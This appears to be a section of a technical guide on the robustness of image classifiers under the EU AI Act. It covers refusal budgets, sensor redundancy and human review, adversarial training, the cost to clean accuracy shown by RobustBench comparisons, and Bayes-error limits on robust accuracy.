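The acceptance criterion should limit the share of inputs the classifier refuses as well as its error rate on the rest, because a classifier that refuses everything never makes a mistake. Refusals also take up staff time. If a lender refers 5% of 100,000 applications a year to staff and each referral takes 15 minutes, that is 1,250 hours of work. An attacker may cause refusals on purpose to overload the staff. In a vehicle, the system needs a safe way to react when the classifier refuses an input and no one can answer in time.

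### A second sensor or a person

Redundancy is the only technical solution that Article 15 names for robustness. Its effect depends on how the system combines the answers. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 2% of safe situations:

| The vehicle brakes if | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone, reports a hazard | 1% | 2% |
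| Either sensor reports a hazard | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both sensors report a hazard | 2% | 0.04% |

A second sensor makes failures to brake rarer but needless braking more common. If needless braking is also dangerous, a designer may want a third sensor and a majority vote, which adds cost, weight and maintenance.

The figures for missed hazards depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If one in ten misses has a cause that affects both sensors, such as fog, the sensors jointly miss about 0.1% of hazards, ten times the rate in the table. A radar is therefore a better backup for a camera than a second camera. The acceptance test should apply each perturbation to the whole system and count joint failures, instead of multiplying separate error rates.

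A person can give the second opinion if there is enough time and the person can see what the classifier may have missed. That works for a loan or a biopsy but hardly for emergency braking. Human review adds labor costs and delay, and a reviewer who sees the classifier's answer first may just agree with it. Reviewing only the alarms saves money but can't catch hazards the classifier missed, so the operator should also have people check a random sample of the "clear" answers.

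### Training a more robust network

None of the remedies so far changes the network itself. Adversarial training does, by solving two problems at once:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, an attack such as PGD searches for the change δ that maximizes the loss $L$. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image, and the cycle repeats. With ten attack steps per image, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and the most robust networks also tend to be large.

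The developer should retrain the network against the same set of input changes that the acceptance criterion uses, because a network trained for one kind of change can remain fragile to another. The developer must then repeat the whole check, because the retrained network has a different decision boundary, and small changes may flip its output in new and dangerous ways.

Robust training also usually lowers clean accuracy. Papers on robust networks seldom show by how much, because they compare their networks with other robust ones. In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks, using published accuracies. The last three columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lack on average:

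| Benchmark | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the same architecture comes closest to isolating how much robust training reduces accuracy. But a buyer who doesn't need robustness could choose any network, so the gap to the best ordinary model is also relevant. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. It misclassifies 6.4% of images, almost 13 times the ordinary model's 0.5%.

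The architecture comparison is approximate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the same one. The accuracies also come from different papers with different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for L∞ used extra training data. Still, only two models in the comparison beat their matched baseline, by 0.4 points each.

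On CIFAR-10, robust training lowers ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points, from 96%. The break-even formula of Raff and colleagues gives a rough estimate of when this loss is worth accepting. If all errors are equally harmful, robust training is worthwhile only when more than about 8% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.9%. The real thresholds are higher because the formula overstates the benefit of robust training.

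Certified training lowers clean accuracy even more. At the same radius of 8/255, the certified CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification competition reached only 57%.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Bunzel cites 2019 work by Tsipras and colleagues for the view that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. As an invented example, suppose one feature of an image indicates the correct class 90% of the time and no small change can alter it. Another 1,000 independent features are each right only 54% of the time, and a small change can reverse them all. A majority vote of the weak features is right about 99.4% of the time, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on them. An attacker can reverse that vote, so a robust classifier has to rely on the one strong feature and will be right only 90% of the time.

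In this example, more training data wouldn't reduce the 9-point loss, because the loss follows from the features themselves. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that real photographs contain many predictive features that small changes can reverse, but not that the robust features are too weak to classify photographs accurately. People can usually recognise both the original and the altered picture, so most images must contain enough robust information to classify them.

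### The limit from overlapping classes

Some errors are unavoidable even without an attacker. A blurred photograph may show a cat or the back of a dog. If 80% of such photographs show cats, a classifier does best by always answering "cat", and it is still wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve over all inputs.

Requiring robustness can raise the minimum error rate. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the true class changes at exactly 5. Without perturbations, a classifier can get every input right. With a perturbation radius of 0.5, every input between 4.5 and 5.5 is within reach of the other class, so no classifier can keep the correct answer over the whole perturbation set for these inputs. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 90%, or 80% at a radius of 1.

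Part of this loss comes from the definition. That part disappears under the error region test if the number really changes from 4.9 to 5.1. Bunzel mentions a 2022 paper on this by Pang and colleagues, "Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition". But if 5.1 is only a faulty measurement of 4.9, the information is lost, and changing the definition can't restore it.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate this limit for real datasets. They treat a robustness requirement as if each input's label also applied to all its neighbours within the radius. This blurs the distribution of each class by convolution. They prove that the blurring can't reduce the Bayes error, which rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one two-class artificial dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another.

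They then calculated a cap on robust accuracy that no classifier should be able to exceed. On the first artificial dataset, whose exact distribution they knew, the cap was 85.72% and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, they estimated a cap of 67.49%. Certified training had reached 62.84% by 2023, which on their account left little room for improvement.

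The principle is sound, but the CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful. A cap on accuracy at 2/255 must also hold at 8/255, since a larger perturbation set only makes the task harder. Yet the best CIFAR-10 network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. For the cap to be correct, AutoAttack would have to have missed violations within 2/255 for at least 7.8% of all test images, even though it searched up to 8/255. Stronger attacks have found no gap of that size for L∞. People also seem to do much better than the cap, with around 90% accuracy at the larger radius.

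One likely reason is that nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small blur around each image in the dataset, a method that is unreliable with 3,072 numbers per image. Their formula, as printed, can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose one class is spread evenly from −3 to −1, the other is spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the radius is 0.9. A classifier that divides them at 0 is correct and robust on every input. But the formula blurs both classes towards the middle, counts the blurred inputs near 0 as lost, and gives an unavoidable error of about 7%.

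Other researchers object that the classes in real datasets are well separated, so the limit hardly matters. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that people gave conflicting labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in a relabelling study. This is good evidence that the classes overlap to some extent. But one careless answer among many is enough to put an image in that third, so the study doesn't show that a third of the images are ambiguous.

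### Can data and scale close the gap?

Results since 2019 give some support to the view that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can shrink. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Bunzel gives a mean of 77.4% for those published in 2024, and the gap has narrowed to 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same years.

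These averages compare different architectures, so better network designs may explain much of the improvement. Extra data probably doesn't explain it on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models are listed as using none. Progress has been much slower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes but no more images than CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-100 network reaches 75.1% clean accuracy, about 20 points below an ordinary network of a similar design.

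Combining networks may work better than training a single one to be both robust and accurate on ordinary images. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier, comes closest to the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a gap of 4.3 points. It has to run both networks for each image, so the buyer needs more computation to recover some of the lost accuracy.

A permanent trade-off between accuracy and robustness is most plausible where people can't tell the classes apart either, as with borderline diagnoses or nearly identical loan applicants. For clear photographs, the accuracy now lost to robust training is probably well above the unavoidable minimum, since people can classify the same pictures despite small changes. But nobody has yet trained a network that is robust at the usual radii and as accurate on unaltered inputs as the best ordinary networks. A supplier can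 measure the current loss for a particular task by training the same architecture with and without adversarial examples and testing both versions on the buyer's data.
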